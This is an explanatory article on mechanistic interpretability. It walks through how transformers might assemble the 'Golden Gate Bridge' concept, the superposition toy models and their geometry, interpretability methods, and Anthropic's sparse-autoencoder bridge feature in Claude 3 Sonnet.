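# How language models represent and assemble concepts: superposition, the residual stream and the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature

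## How a transformer could build the concept "Golden Gate Bridge"

A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. Nobody programs concepts into it, yet a trained model will answer questions about the Golden Gate Bridge whether they name it, describe an orange suspension bridge in San Francisco, or are written in another language. Something in the network presumably links these descriptions. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that looks for such links by breaking trained networks into parts and working out what the parts compute.

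Many researchers think of a concept as a direction in a space with very many dimensions. In this view, the directions for different concepts overlap because there are more concepts than dimensions, and the network builds its representation of a phrase from the words over several steps. "Golden Gate Bridge" became the stock example in 2024, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a direction for it inside their model Claude 3 Sonnet. It is a useful example because none of its words alone refers to the bridge, so a network that treats the bridge as one thing has to combine the words first.

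### From four tokens to one name

Most language models are decoder-only transformers. They read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Models divide text differently, but this example treats each word of "the Golden Gate Bridge" as one token, with "the" at position 1, "Golden" at 2, "Gate" at 3 and "Bridge" at 4.

At each position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. It begins as the token's embedding, which is the same wherever that token occurs. "Bridge" therefore starts out the same in "Golden Gate Bridge" as in "Brooklyn Bridge", apart from a marker of position that some designs add. Each layer then adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls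 this sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The stream does no processing itself, but later layers can read what earlier layers wrote to it. A contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative. The paper reports hints that some components do this, so the stream can lose information even though layers only add to it.

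Each layer has two parts, an attention layer and an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and at each position the update is

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention + MLP

where x(l) is the residual stream on entering layer l. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this form schematic. It leaves out a normalization step, and it hides an order that matters for the bridge. In the exact equations that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, the attention output goes into the stream first and the MLP layer reads the updated stream. An MLP layer can thus combine, within the same layer, what attention has only just brought in.

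Attention layers consist of attention heads, which work in parallel and are the only components that move information between positions. The output of one head at "Bridge", position 4, is a weighted sum over the streams it can read:

output = a₁x₁W + a₂x₂W + a₃x₃W + a₄x₄W

Here x₁ to x₄ are the residual streams at the four positions as they enter the layer. The matrix W, the product of a "value" and an "output" matrix, transforms each of them in the same way. To get the weights a₁ to a₄, the head computes a query vector from the stream at "Bridge" and a key vector from each stream it can read. It then takes the inner product of the query with each key, scales the results and passes them through a softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. The weights determine where the head copies from and W determines what it copies, and Elhage and colleagues stress that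 these are separate. Because W has a low rank, each head reads from and writes to only a small subspace of the stream, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) explains.

The sum stops at position 4 because a head in a decoder-only model reads only its own position and earlier ones. "Golden" therefore gets no information from "Gate", and a later mention of San Francisco cannot help the model interpret "Bridge". The model has not read the whole name until it reaches "Bridge". Some information about the bridge could still be present at "Gate", since the model is already predicting the next token there and "Bridge" is an obvious candidate.

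These equations allow at least two routes. Heads in one layer could copy from "Golden" and from "Gate" straight to "Bridge". Or a head could copy "Golden" to "Gate", an MLP layer could form "Golden Gate" there, and a head in a later layer could copy the result to "Bridge". The longer route needs at least one more layer, because a head can read only what earlier layers have written. This route relies on attention to the previous token, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* treats as something that probably every language model implements.

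The MLP layer can then combine the information gathered at "Bridge" into a single concept. It works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds its own output vector to the stream in proportion to the result. With made-up numbers, a neuron might receive 1 if the stream carries "Golden Gate" and another 1 if it carries "bridge", then subtract a threshold of 1.5. Either part alone gives −0.5, which the common ReLU function sets to zero, while both together give 0.5, so the neuron fires. A purely linear layer could not single out the pair in this way, because its response to the pair would be the sum of its responses to the parts.

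After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### What it means for a concept to be a direction

A feature is a property or entity that the model represents, such as "the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge". According to the linear representation hypothesis, features correspond to directions in activation space, the space of all the vectors a stream could hold. Zhao writes the strength of a feature as an inner product,

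z = v · x

where x is the residual stream at some layer and position and v is the feature direction. One multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products; the larger the total, the more strongly the model represents the feature there. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the same idea from the writing side and treats the hidden vector as a sum of one vector for each concept present. At "Bridge" that sum might hold a vector for the landmark, one for proper names and one for English text. The stream has far fewer dimensions than a model has features to represent, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out, so the directions have to overlap, an arrangement known as superposition.

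How well the evidence supports the linear representation hypothesis depends on how much the hypothesis is taken to claim. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) adopt a distinction between a strong version, in which all features have linear directions, and a weak version, in which some do. Two openly available models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, provide clear counterexamples to the strong version because they arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The weak version is close to irrefutable, but it gives little basis for generalizing. Finding a direction for one feature in one model does not establish that another feature has one, or that the same feature has one in a later model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses.

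The best-known mathematical theory of linear representations starts from pairs of opposites such as "king" and "queen". Lee and colleagues note that it does not extend naturally to a feature like the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite. The theory's proofs also cover only the last layer, while the bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from a middle one. The evidence for the bridge feature therefore has to come from experiments alone. The bridge may also be an easy case for linear representation. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. The researchers studied relations, so their result is only a hint about a single famous landmark.

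### The account and its four claims

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a philosophical paper that draws together other people's experiments, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use the bridge to explain how a model could get from words to a concept and from the concept to facts. They suggest that the token "bridge" alone might activate a general bridge feature. If "Golden Gate" came before it, attention heads bring that information to the position of "Bridge", and an MLP layer combines the two so that a specific "Golden Gate Bridge" feature becomes more active. Unlike loudness, the bridge does not come in degrees, so they take the strength of the feature to reflect how salient the bridge is in the context. The weights of the MLP layer then add what the model has learned about the bridge, such as its location in San Francisco, to the residual stream at the position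 of the name, where later positions can pick it up.

To show how weights could hold facts, Beckmann and Queloz describe an idealized MLP layer in which one neuron stands for the whole bridge. The layer's first matrix combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into that neuron, the nonlinear function lets the signal through only if it is strong enough, and the second matrix turns it into an output vector that is perhaps

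0.9 × "San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss"

where each name in quotation marks stands for a feature direction. The three coefficients are inventions for the sake of illustration; Beckmann and Queloz did not measure them in any model. The "perhaps" is theirs, and they add that features rarely line up with single neurons in practice.

Beckmann and Queloz describe the role of attention heads in two ways. In one passage, the heads retrieve the complete "Golden Gate Bridge" feature from earlier positions. In another, they bring only "Golden Gate", and the MLP layer does the combining. Both descriptions could be right about different texts. If an earlier sentence has already named the bridge, a head can fetch the complete feature from there. At the first mention, no earlier position has access to the whole name, so the heads can fetch only its parts or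 a prediction of it. Finding the feature active at "Bridge" does not show which of these happened. Beckmann and Queloz also allow that heads recall some information through their own matrices while moving it, so the division of labor between heads and MLP layers is not strict.

The account breaks down into four claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

1. The concept has a direction. Some direction in the stream tracks this bridge in particular, and does not merely respond to bridges or to San Francisco.
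2. Directions overlap. The model represents more features than the stream has dimensions, at the price of some false signal when one active feature leaks into the readout of another.
3. Attention transports and MLP layers combine. Heads bring the earlier words to "Bridge", and MLP layers there turn the parts into the specific feature and attach facts to it.
4. The feature gains strength over layers. The model builds it up in stages, with no single layer at which it appears complete.

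If researchers find a direction for a concept at one layer, they have evidence that the model represents the concept that way, but almost none about how the model built it. To show that the feature grows across layers, they would have to measure it at several depths and have some reason to think it is the same feature each time. To support the claim about attention and MLP layers, they would have to intervene on those components.

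### Probing, patching, ablation and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They run the model on texts that mention the Golden Gate Bridge and texts that don't, record the residual stream x at a chosen layer and position, and fit a vector w and an offset b so that w · x + b is positive for the first group and negative for the second. If the probe also works on new texts, the information is present at that point in linear form. But if none of the texts in the second group mentions a bridge of any kind, a probe that detects bridges in general will score just as well as one that detects the Golden Gate Bridge. If a probe fails, the researchers may have picked the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues recount that in a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white discs reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy,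 while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99 percent. Zhao warns that even a perfect probe may pick up a correlate that the model never uses.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic experiment with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Researchers save the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then run the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

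*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two experiments by the direction of the swap. In a clean run, the model behaves as usual; in a corrupted run, a changed prompt has removed the behavior. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The paper's hypothetical example closely resembles "Golden Gate Bridge". In a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Corrupting either word, the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Restoring them one at a time in a corrupted run works only for the neuron, because the head's output isn't enough while "Peace" is still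 corrupted.

Where a circuit needs two inputs at once, as the account supposes for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", restoring only one may change nothing even though both matter. An unchanged output may therefore not mean that the relevant information lay elsewhere, contrary to the rule in *PatchLens*. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts, so swapping one bridge for another would miss any mechanism that handles bridges in general. The results also depend on technical choices. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of measuring the output and corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretations.

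Ablation is a cruder method, in which researchers set a component's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and see how the model's behavior changes. If the model no longer places the bridge in San Francisco after they ablate an MLP layer, the layer mattered, but perhaps only because it carried the information that the text is in English or that the sentence asks for a place. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, because zero has no special meaning for an activation, but they recommend patching over either in most situations. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other attention heads sometimes compensate when one is ablated. In one study, they made up about 70% of the lost contribution.

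In steering, researchers set the strength of a feature direction themselves and read what the model writes. If a push along the supposed bridge direction makes the model write about the bridge, the direction can cause such text, which a probe cannot show. But the push may be far stronger than any that occurs in normal use, and because directions overlap, it can also change other features. Steering also skips the assembly, since researchers add the feature directly, whether or not the text contains the words "Golden" and "Gate".

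## The toy model with five features in two dimensions

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers cannot look up whether the features' directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training networks small enough that they could choose the features and plot every direction. Their best-known network has to represent five features in two dimensions. It processes no text and has no attention heads, and they used it to test only whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions and still recover them.

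### The network and its task

Each input is a list x of five numbers, one for the strength of each feature. (Here x stands for the features themselves, not for the residual stream.) The network squeezes the list into a vector h with two entries and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each of the five columns of the matrix W is the direction of one feature in the plane. The vector h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. To read the features back, the network takes the inner product of h with each of the same five directions, adds a bias b for each feature, and applies the ReLU function.

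Elhage and colleagues generated the inputs at random. Each feature is zero with a probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes any strength between 0 and 1 with equal chance. They chose sparse inputs because most features of real data are rare. Few tokens in a body of text refer to Martin Luther King, for example. Training minimizes

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

over all inputs and features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. An error on an important feature costs more, which stands in for the fact that some features help a real network with its task more than others do.

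### From two directions to a pentagon

When every feature is always active, the network represents the two most important features along perpendicular directions and drops the other three. A linear version, without the ReLU, does the same at any sparsity. Its loss rewards each feature the network represents and penalizes each pair of overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues show that the benefit of representing a feature beyond the number of dimensions never outweighs the penalty for the overlap it causes.

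The ReLU changes this once features are sparse. At 80 percent sparsity, the network represents the four most important features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. If only one of them is active, the other gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the overlap causes no error. If both are active at the same strength, they cancel and the network recovers neither. At 90 percent sparsity, the network represents all five features, arranged as a pentagon. Neighboring directions are less than 90 degrees apart, so an active feature also gives its neighbors positive readings that are false. The ReLU lets these through unless a negative bias first pushes them below zero.

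To study how the network switches between arrangements, Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features in one dimension and varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Depending on the setting, the trained network ignored the second feature, gave it the only dimension, or stored both features in opposite directions, with sharp borders between these outcomes. They are sharp because the calculated loss curves of the arrangements cross, and the best arrangement changes abruptly at the crossing, as in a phase change in physics. A fourth arrangement may also be possible. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a later calculation, for a version without biases, in which two features that are both important and seldom zero can end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

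The pentagon breaks if one of its five otherwise equal features becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the rest. The network then drops that feature and arranges the other four as two opposite pairs. Training doesn't always find the best arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues trained each two-dimensional network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features split into small groups, such as pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, and different groups sit at right angles to each other. Each feature in a pair uses half a dimension, and each feature in a pentagon uses two fifths. The researchers suspected that this geometry was partly a quirk of their setup. Shi and colleagues describe another toy model, with a different loss, in which the features tend to form one large block instead.

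### The pentagon in numbers

Suppose the five feature directions are vectors of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered in order around the circle. The inner product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbors and −0.809 for features two steps apart. The table gives the five readings for three inputs whose active features have strength 1, first as raw inner products and then after adding a bias of −0.309 and applying the ReLU.

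| Active features | Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | before bias | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 | after bias and ReLU | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | before bias | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | after bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | before bias | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | after bias and ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

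When only feature 1 is active, the bias removes both false signals but also weakens the true one. The network can compensate by lengthening its directions. At a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.447, a feature of strength 1 reads 1 again, but a feature of strength 0.5 reads only 0.28, and one below 0.31 reads 0. A smaller bias would preserve more of the weak features but let some false signals through.

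When features 1 and 3 are both active, the model's output is completely wrong. Each lowers the other's reading by 0.809, so both are missing from the output. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, receives a false signal from both that is large enough to remain after the bias is applied. The model reconstructs two active features perfectly if they are neighbors. If all five features are active at the same strength, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

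The pentagon therefore works only if several features are rarely active at once. At 90 percent sparsity, 33 percent of inputs contain exactly one active feature and 8 percent contain two or more. At 80 percent sparsity, the share with two or more rises to 26 percent, and the network does better by dropping the least important feature and arranging the remaining four in two opposite pairs.

### Overlapping directions and neurons with several meanings

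Many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers proposed superposition as an explanation, but a neuron can be polysemantic without it. If two features in two dimensions each lie along the axis of one neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues also describe networks that had enough dimensions to give every feature its own, but in which the random starting weights still led several features to end up on the same neuron.

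For this reason Shi and colleagues define superposition by the feature directions. The directions have to overlap, and some decoder has to recover each feature to within a stated error. A definition based on single numbers would make little sense in the residual stream anyway, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve "neuron" for places such as MLP layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately and so gives the axes a special role.

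### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

A space of m dimensions has room for m directions at right angles. If small deviations are allowed, the number can grow exponentially with m. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a standard proof that uses random vectors. They fill each vector with random plus and minus signs and scale it to length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is an average of m random signs, so it is usually close to zero, and the probability that it exceeds a tolerance μ in either direction is at most 2·exp(−mμ²/2). Summing this probability over all pairs of n vectors shows that a suitable set exists if

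m ≥ 4 ln(n) / μ²

By this formula, doubling the width squares the number of vectors that are certain to fit.

Popular explanations often illustrate the effect with the claim that 100 dimensions can hold 100,000 vectors with every pair between 88 and 92 degrees apart. The claim is false. According to the Welch bound, a result from 1974, any n unit vectors in m dimensions include a pair whose cosine has an absolute value of at least

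√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For 100,000 vectors in 100 dimensions this comes to 0.09995, so at least one pair must be less than about 84 degrees apart or more than about 96. If every pair must be between 88 and 92 degrees apart, no cosine can exceed 0.035 in absolute value. The same bound then allows at most 113 vectors in 100 dimensions, only 13 more than fit at exact right angles.

The number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, but the rate depends heavily on how far from 90 degrees the angles may be. By the formula for random vectors, 100,000 vectors between 88 and 92 degrees apart fit into about 38,000 dimensions. If cosines of up to 0.1 are acceptable, about 4,600 dimensions are enough, and 10,000 dimensions, a plausible width for a large language model, have room for some 70 billion vectors. A model of that width would not run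 out of directions, but reading several features at once is a harder problem.

### Reading several features at once

How much a network can recover from overlapping directions depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues study the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, point in opposite directions along a single dimension, so that h = f₁ − f₂. They measure recovery by R², which is 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. The best linear readout of either feature has an R² of 1/2, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are active. Its R² is 0.89 if each feature is active 10 percent of the time and 0.99 at 1 percent. A linear probe can score poorly on a feature that a simple nonlinear readout would recover almost perfectly.

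In larger spaces the overlaps are smaller, but the false signals add up. If k features of strength 1 are active and no two directions overlap by more than μ, the total false signal in any readout is at most kμ. To keep the error fixed as k grows, μ has to shrink in proportion to 1/k, and because the required width is proportional to 1/μ², it grows as k². Garg and colleagues prove that if one fixed set of linear readouts has to work for every combination of k active features, the width must grow almost as fast as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features that could have produced the vector needs a width that grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

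Garg and colleagues also find that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each linear readout hardly raises the number of features. Their guarantee has to hold for every allowed combination, including two features active at once, which is where the ReLU fails in the example with two features in one dimension. The ReLU still made the decisive difference in that example because the R² is an average in which this combination hardly counts.

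A language model may not need such a strict guarantee. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active features first, draws all the directions at random, and asks how often the linear readout then fails. A width proportional to k, the number of active features, is then enough. For 100,000 features with 10 active, an error below 0.5 and a 1 percent risk of failure, the formula in Garg and colleagues' proof gives about 22,000 dimensions and Vompa's gives about 1,350. With 20 active features, the figures rise to about 88,000 and 2,700. The lower figures assume random directions, which training need not produce, and allow the model to misread some combinations of features.

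The toy network uses the same direction to write a feature and to read it, but Garg and colleagues point out that these directions can differ. An accurate readout requires each reading direction to be nearly orthogonal to the writing directions of the other features, but the writing directions may lie close together if the vectors are long enough. Later layers therefore don't necessarily confuse two features that have similar directions in the residual stream.

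### Features that occur together

The five toy features occur independently, but in real text the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco often appear together. Elhage and colleagues tried pairs of features that were always active together and found that the network put them at right angles if it had room and side by side if it did not. With even less room, it merged them into a single direction. Features that never occurred together usually pointed in opposite directions.

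In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the artificial inputs with word statistics from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words, occurred in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs, then trained a network of the same form as the toy model to compress and reconstruct these records. Here the overlap between directions often helped. The presence of "December" raised the network's output for "Christmas", but when all twelve months were present their contributions nearly cancelled, which kept that output low if "Christmas" was absent. The directions for the months formed a circle, because "January" occurs more often with "December" and "February" than with "August".

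The clearest case is "Beatles", a word too rare to get anything close to a dimension of its own. It was almost impossible to recover when presented alone. In 81 percent of the test passages containing it, the other words improved its reading. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

Prieto and colleagues explain this partly by the size of the weights each approach needs. If the network separates features by filtering out interference, each feature needs a direction of about full length. If it exploits correlations, it needs much smaller weights in total. Accordingly, helpful overlap appeared mainly in networks with very few dimensions or with weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights. Words benefited in different ways. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent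 words to an R² of at least 0.5, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout.

If language models exploit correlations too, the directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco should overlap more than chance would predict, and a passage about the city should make the bridge easier to detect. The drawback is that in an unusual combination, such as Vompa's example "Christmas in July", a model has to recover both features without help from the features that usually accompany them, so it still has to limit interference.

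### From the toy network to language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that superposition may help explain scaling laws, the observation that the prediction error, or loss, of language models falls as a power of their size. If a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, and their directions spread out evenly, the average squared overlap between two directions is 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. In the paper's toy model, the loss also falls in proportion to 1/m when most features are in superposition. The researchers also compared openly available language models of different widths and, as Shi and colleagues report, found that the loss is inversely proportional to the width raised to the power of 0.91 ± 0.04. This exponent is close to the predicted 1, which is slightly outside the margin of error.

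That agreement is encouraging but indirect evidence. The comparison treats tokens as the features and measures overlap only in the matrix that turns the final stream into scores for the next token, so it does not show that interference causes the loss in the rest of the network. Shi and colleagues suggest testing more directly whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the model's width or the statistics of the features.

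The case for overlap in language models still rests mostly on comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions. The toy network shows that ordinary training can find an overlapping arrangement and that the features remain readable. But it is not evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, because the researchers built the features in as directions. It also does not show how many features a language model has.

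The toy model's loss also requires an accurate reading of every feature on every input, which a language model's training does not. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein removed this requirement in a quick experiment of about 30 hours. Their network had 100 features, two dimensions and no ReLU, and the loss counted only the error on one target feature per example. The network gave all 100 features a direction, and when they tested the features one at a time, the correct one had the highest reading in 31 cases. With sparser inputs, the number passed 50. Commenters objected that the task was too easy because the loss did not penalize reading inactive features as active. Language models lie somewhere between the two setups. Their usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct next token, but a high score for a wrong token lowers that probability.

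The toy network also has one ReLU for each feature it reads, five for its two dimensions. An MLP layer has far too few neurons to give each of millions of features its own, so features would have to share neurons, both when the layer reads existing features and when it computes new ones.

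## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

If features share neurons, researchers will miss them by inspecting one neuron at a time. Unlike in the toy network, they must also identify the features and their directions from the activations alone. The usual method is dictionary learning, which searches for a large set of directions such that any activation can be rebuilt from a few of them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and found millions of directions, including the one for the bridge.

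### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, which itself stays unchanged. It starts from a vector into which the model has already squeezed its features and spreads it out over a much longer list, most of whose entries are zero. Its first layer, the encoder, computes the entries:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

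Here x is the residual stream at one position, eᵢ is the direction along which the encoder reads entry i, and bᵢ is an offset. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the stream from the list:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each entry has its own direction dᵢ, which contributes in proportion to fᵢ, and c is a constant vector. The directions dᵢ form the dictionary. In its papers, Anthropic calls the dictionary's units "features", but "latents" is safer because a unit learned in this training may not match anything the model itself uses.

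Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize, on average,

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active latent, and λ sets its weight. Without the lengths ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

The pentagon from the toy network shows why the penalty matters. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the vector is direction 1. The same vector also equals 1.618 times direction 2 plus 1.618 times direction 5, the two neighbors. Both descriptions rebuild it perfectly, so the first term of the loss is zero for each. The penalty is 1λ for the true description and 3.24λ for the other, so training favors the true one.

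The sparsity penalty can favor the wrong description. Suppose two features at right angles always occur together, each at strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single latent that points halfway between them incurs only 1.41λ. The penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose a single latent with a direction of length 1 accounts for a vector, and its true strength is a. The loss for an activation f is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, so in this simple case the activation is 2.5 too low, and any feature weaker than 2.5 gets an activation of zero. They believe this effect, known as shrinkage, significantly harms sparse autoencoders.

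### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders of different sizes on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the residual stream because they expected to find abstract features there, and because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. The autoencoders' training text resembled Sonnet's own training text but included no images or conversations formatted as chats with an assistant. The larger autoencoders contain many dead latents, which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

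| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live latents, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, which for the largest is less than one latent in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the residual stream, so they miss up to 35 percent, some of which may be information the model uses.

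The 12 million live latents certainly far outnumber the dimensions of Sonnet's residual stream, although Anthropic has not published its width. That figure is not a count of the model's features, because the researchers fixed the size of each dictionary before training it. They think the set they found is probably orders of magnitude short of complete, and that finding all the features in all layers would take more computation than training the model did.

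### What activates the bridge latent

The latent for the bridge is labeled 34M/31164353, which is the dictionary followed by the latent's number in it. Templeton and colleagues print five of the text passages that activate it most. In one, somebody wants to see the bridge before sunset, and in another, the writer compares a different structure to it. All five contain the full English name, so these passages alone can't show whether the latent represents the bridge or just the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge".

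Two further tests distinguish between these possibilities, because a latent that merely recognized three English words would fail both. The researchers gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several other languages, including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, after deleting any English in parentheses. In every case the bridge latent had the highest average activation of all latents. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The researchers picked the pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so this test doesn't measure how often the latent responds to pictures of the bridge in general.

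To find out how specific the latent is, Templeton and colleagues drew about 1,000 of its activations from the training text and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, rate each on a scale with four steps:

- 0: the latent's description is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it relates to the passage only vaguely, or not near the highlighted words.
- 2: it relates loosely to the highlighted words, or to the text near them.
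- 3: it cleanly identifies the text that activated the latent.

Where the activation was strong, the ratings were consistently high. The researchers checked a number of them by hand.

These ratings measure how often the bridge is present when the latent is active, so a latent that responded to only half of all mentions could still get perfect ratings. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how often a latent is active when its concept is present, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. Their basic check of sensitivity was the Wikipedia sentences. They also chose the bridge latent as one of four with straightforward meanings and did not present the four as typical of the dictionaries.

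### Weak activations

The latent activates strongly almost only on references to the bridge. It also activates weakly on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments, and Claude 3 Opus's ratings of the text's relevance to the bridge drop as the activation gets weaker. Critics objected that most activations are weak. By their reading of Anthropic's chart, the median activation fell on text that Claude 3 Opus had rated irrelevant. If they are right, the name "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the latent only when it is strongly active, and a researcher can infer little from weak activation about whether the text concerns the bridge.

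Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for the weak activations. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central the text is to the concept, in which case a weak response to another San Francisco landmark would be meaningful. The autoencoder might have failed to separate neighboring features, which would be a flaw in the dictionary rather than the model. Overlapping features in the residual stream might also interfere with the bridge direction. Finally, the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. The researchers did not establish which explanation holds for the bridge feature.

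"Scaling Monosemanticity" expresses little concern about the weakest activations. Rounding small values to zero can make latents more specific without increasing the reconstruction error much, and the largest activations have the most effect on what the model writes. That is a good reason to trust the latent's name when it is strongly active, but not to treat the name as a complete description, because weak activations can matter in combination if they are frequent. Also, if a latent responded strongly to the bridge and weakly to a second feature, its top examples would show only the bridge.

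Different labellers can also describe the same latent differently. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring public dictionaries, lists two automatic descriptions for a latent from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model by Google DeepMind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described it as references to the "Golden Gate" landmark in San Francisco, while GPT-4o mini described it as references to the word "Golden", particularly in connection with awards and achievements.

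### Clamping the latent

The tests so far concern what activates the latent. To see what it does to the model's output, Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. In the reconstruction they set, or "clamped", the latent to a chosen value α, then added the error back. Because the decoder is a plain sum, the new stream is

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

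The intervention therefore shifts the residual stream along one direction and leaves in place whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. The researchers applied the shift at every token position. When they set the bridge latent to ten times the highest value it had reached in the training text, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

This result is good evidence for the label because the researchers had named the latent after the texts that activate it, without looking at its effects. When they then clamped it in conversations where it was otherwise inactive, the output matched the name. A related latent, for transit infrastructure, had a broader effect. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts that with this latent at five times its maximum, Sonnet's brief advice on how to get to a nearby grocery store changed from walking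 to walking across the bridge.

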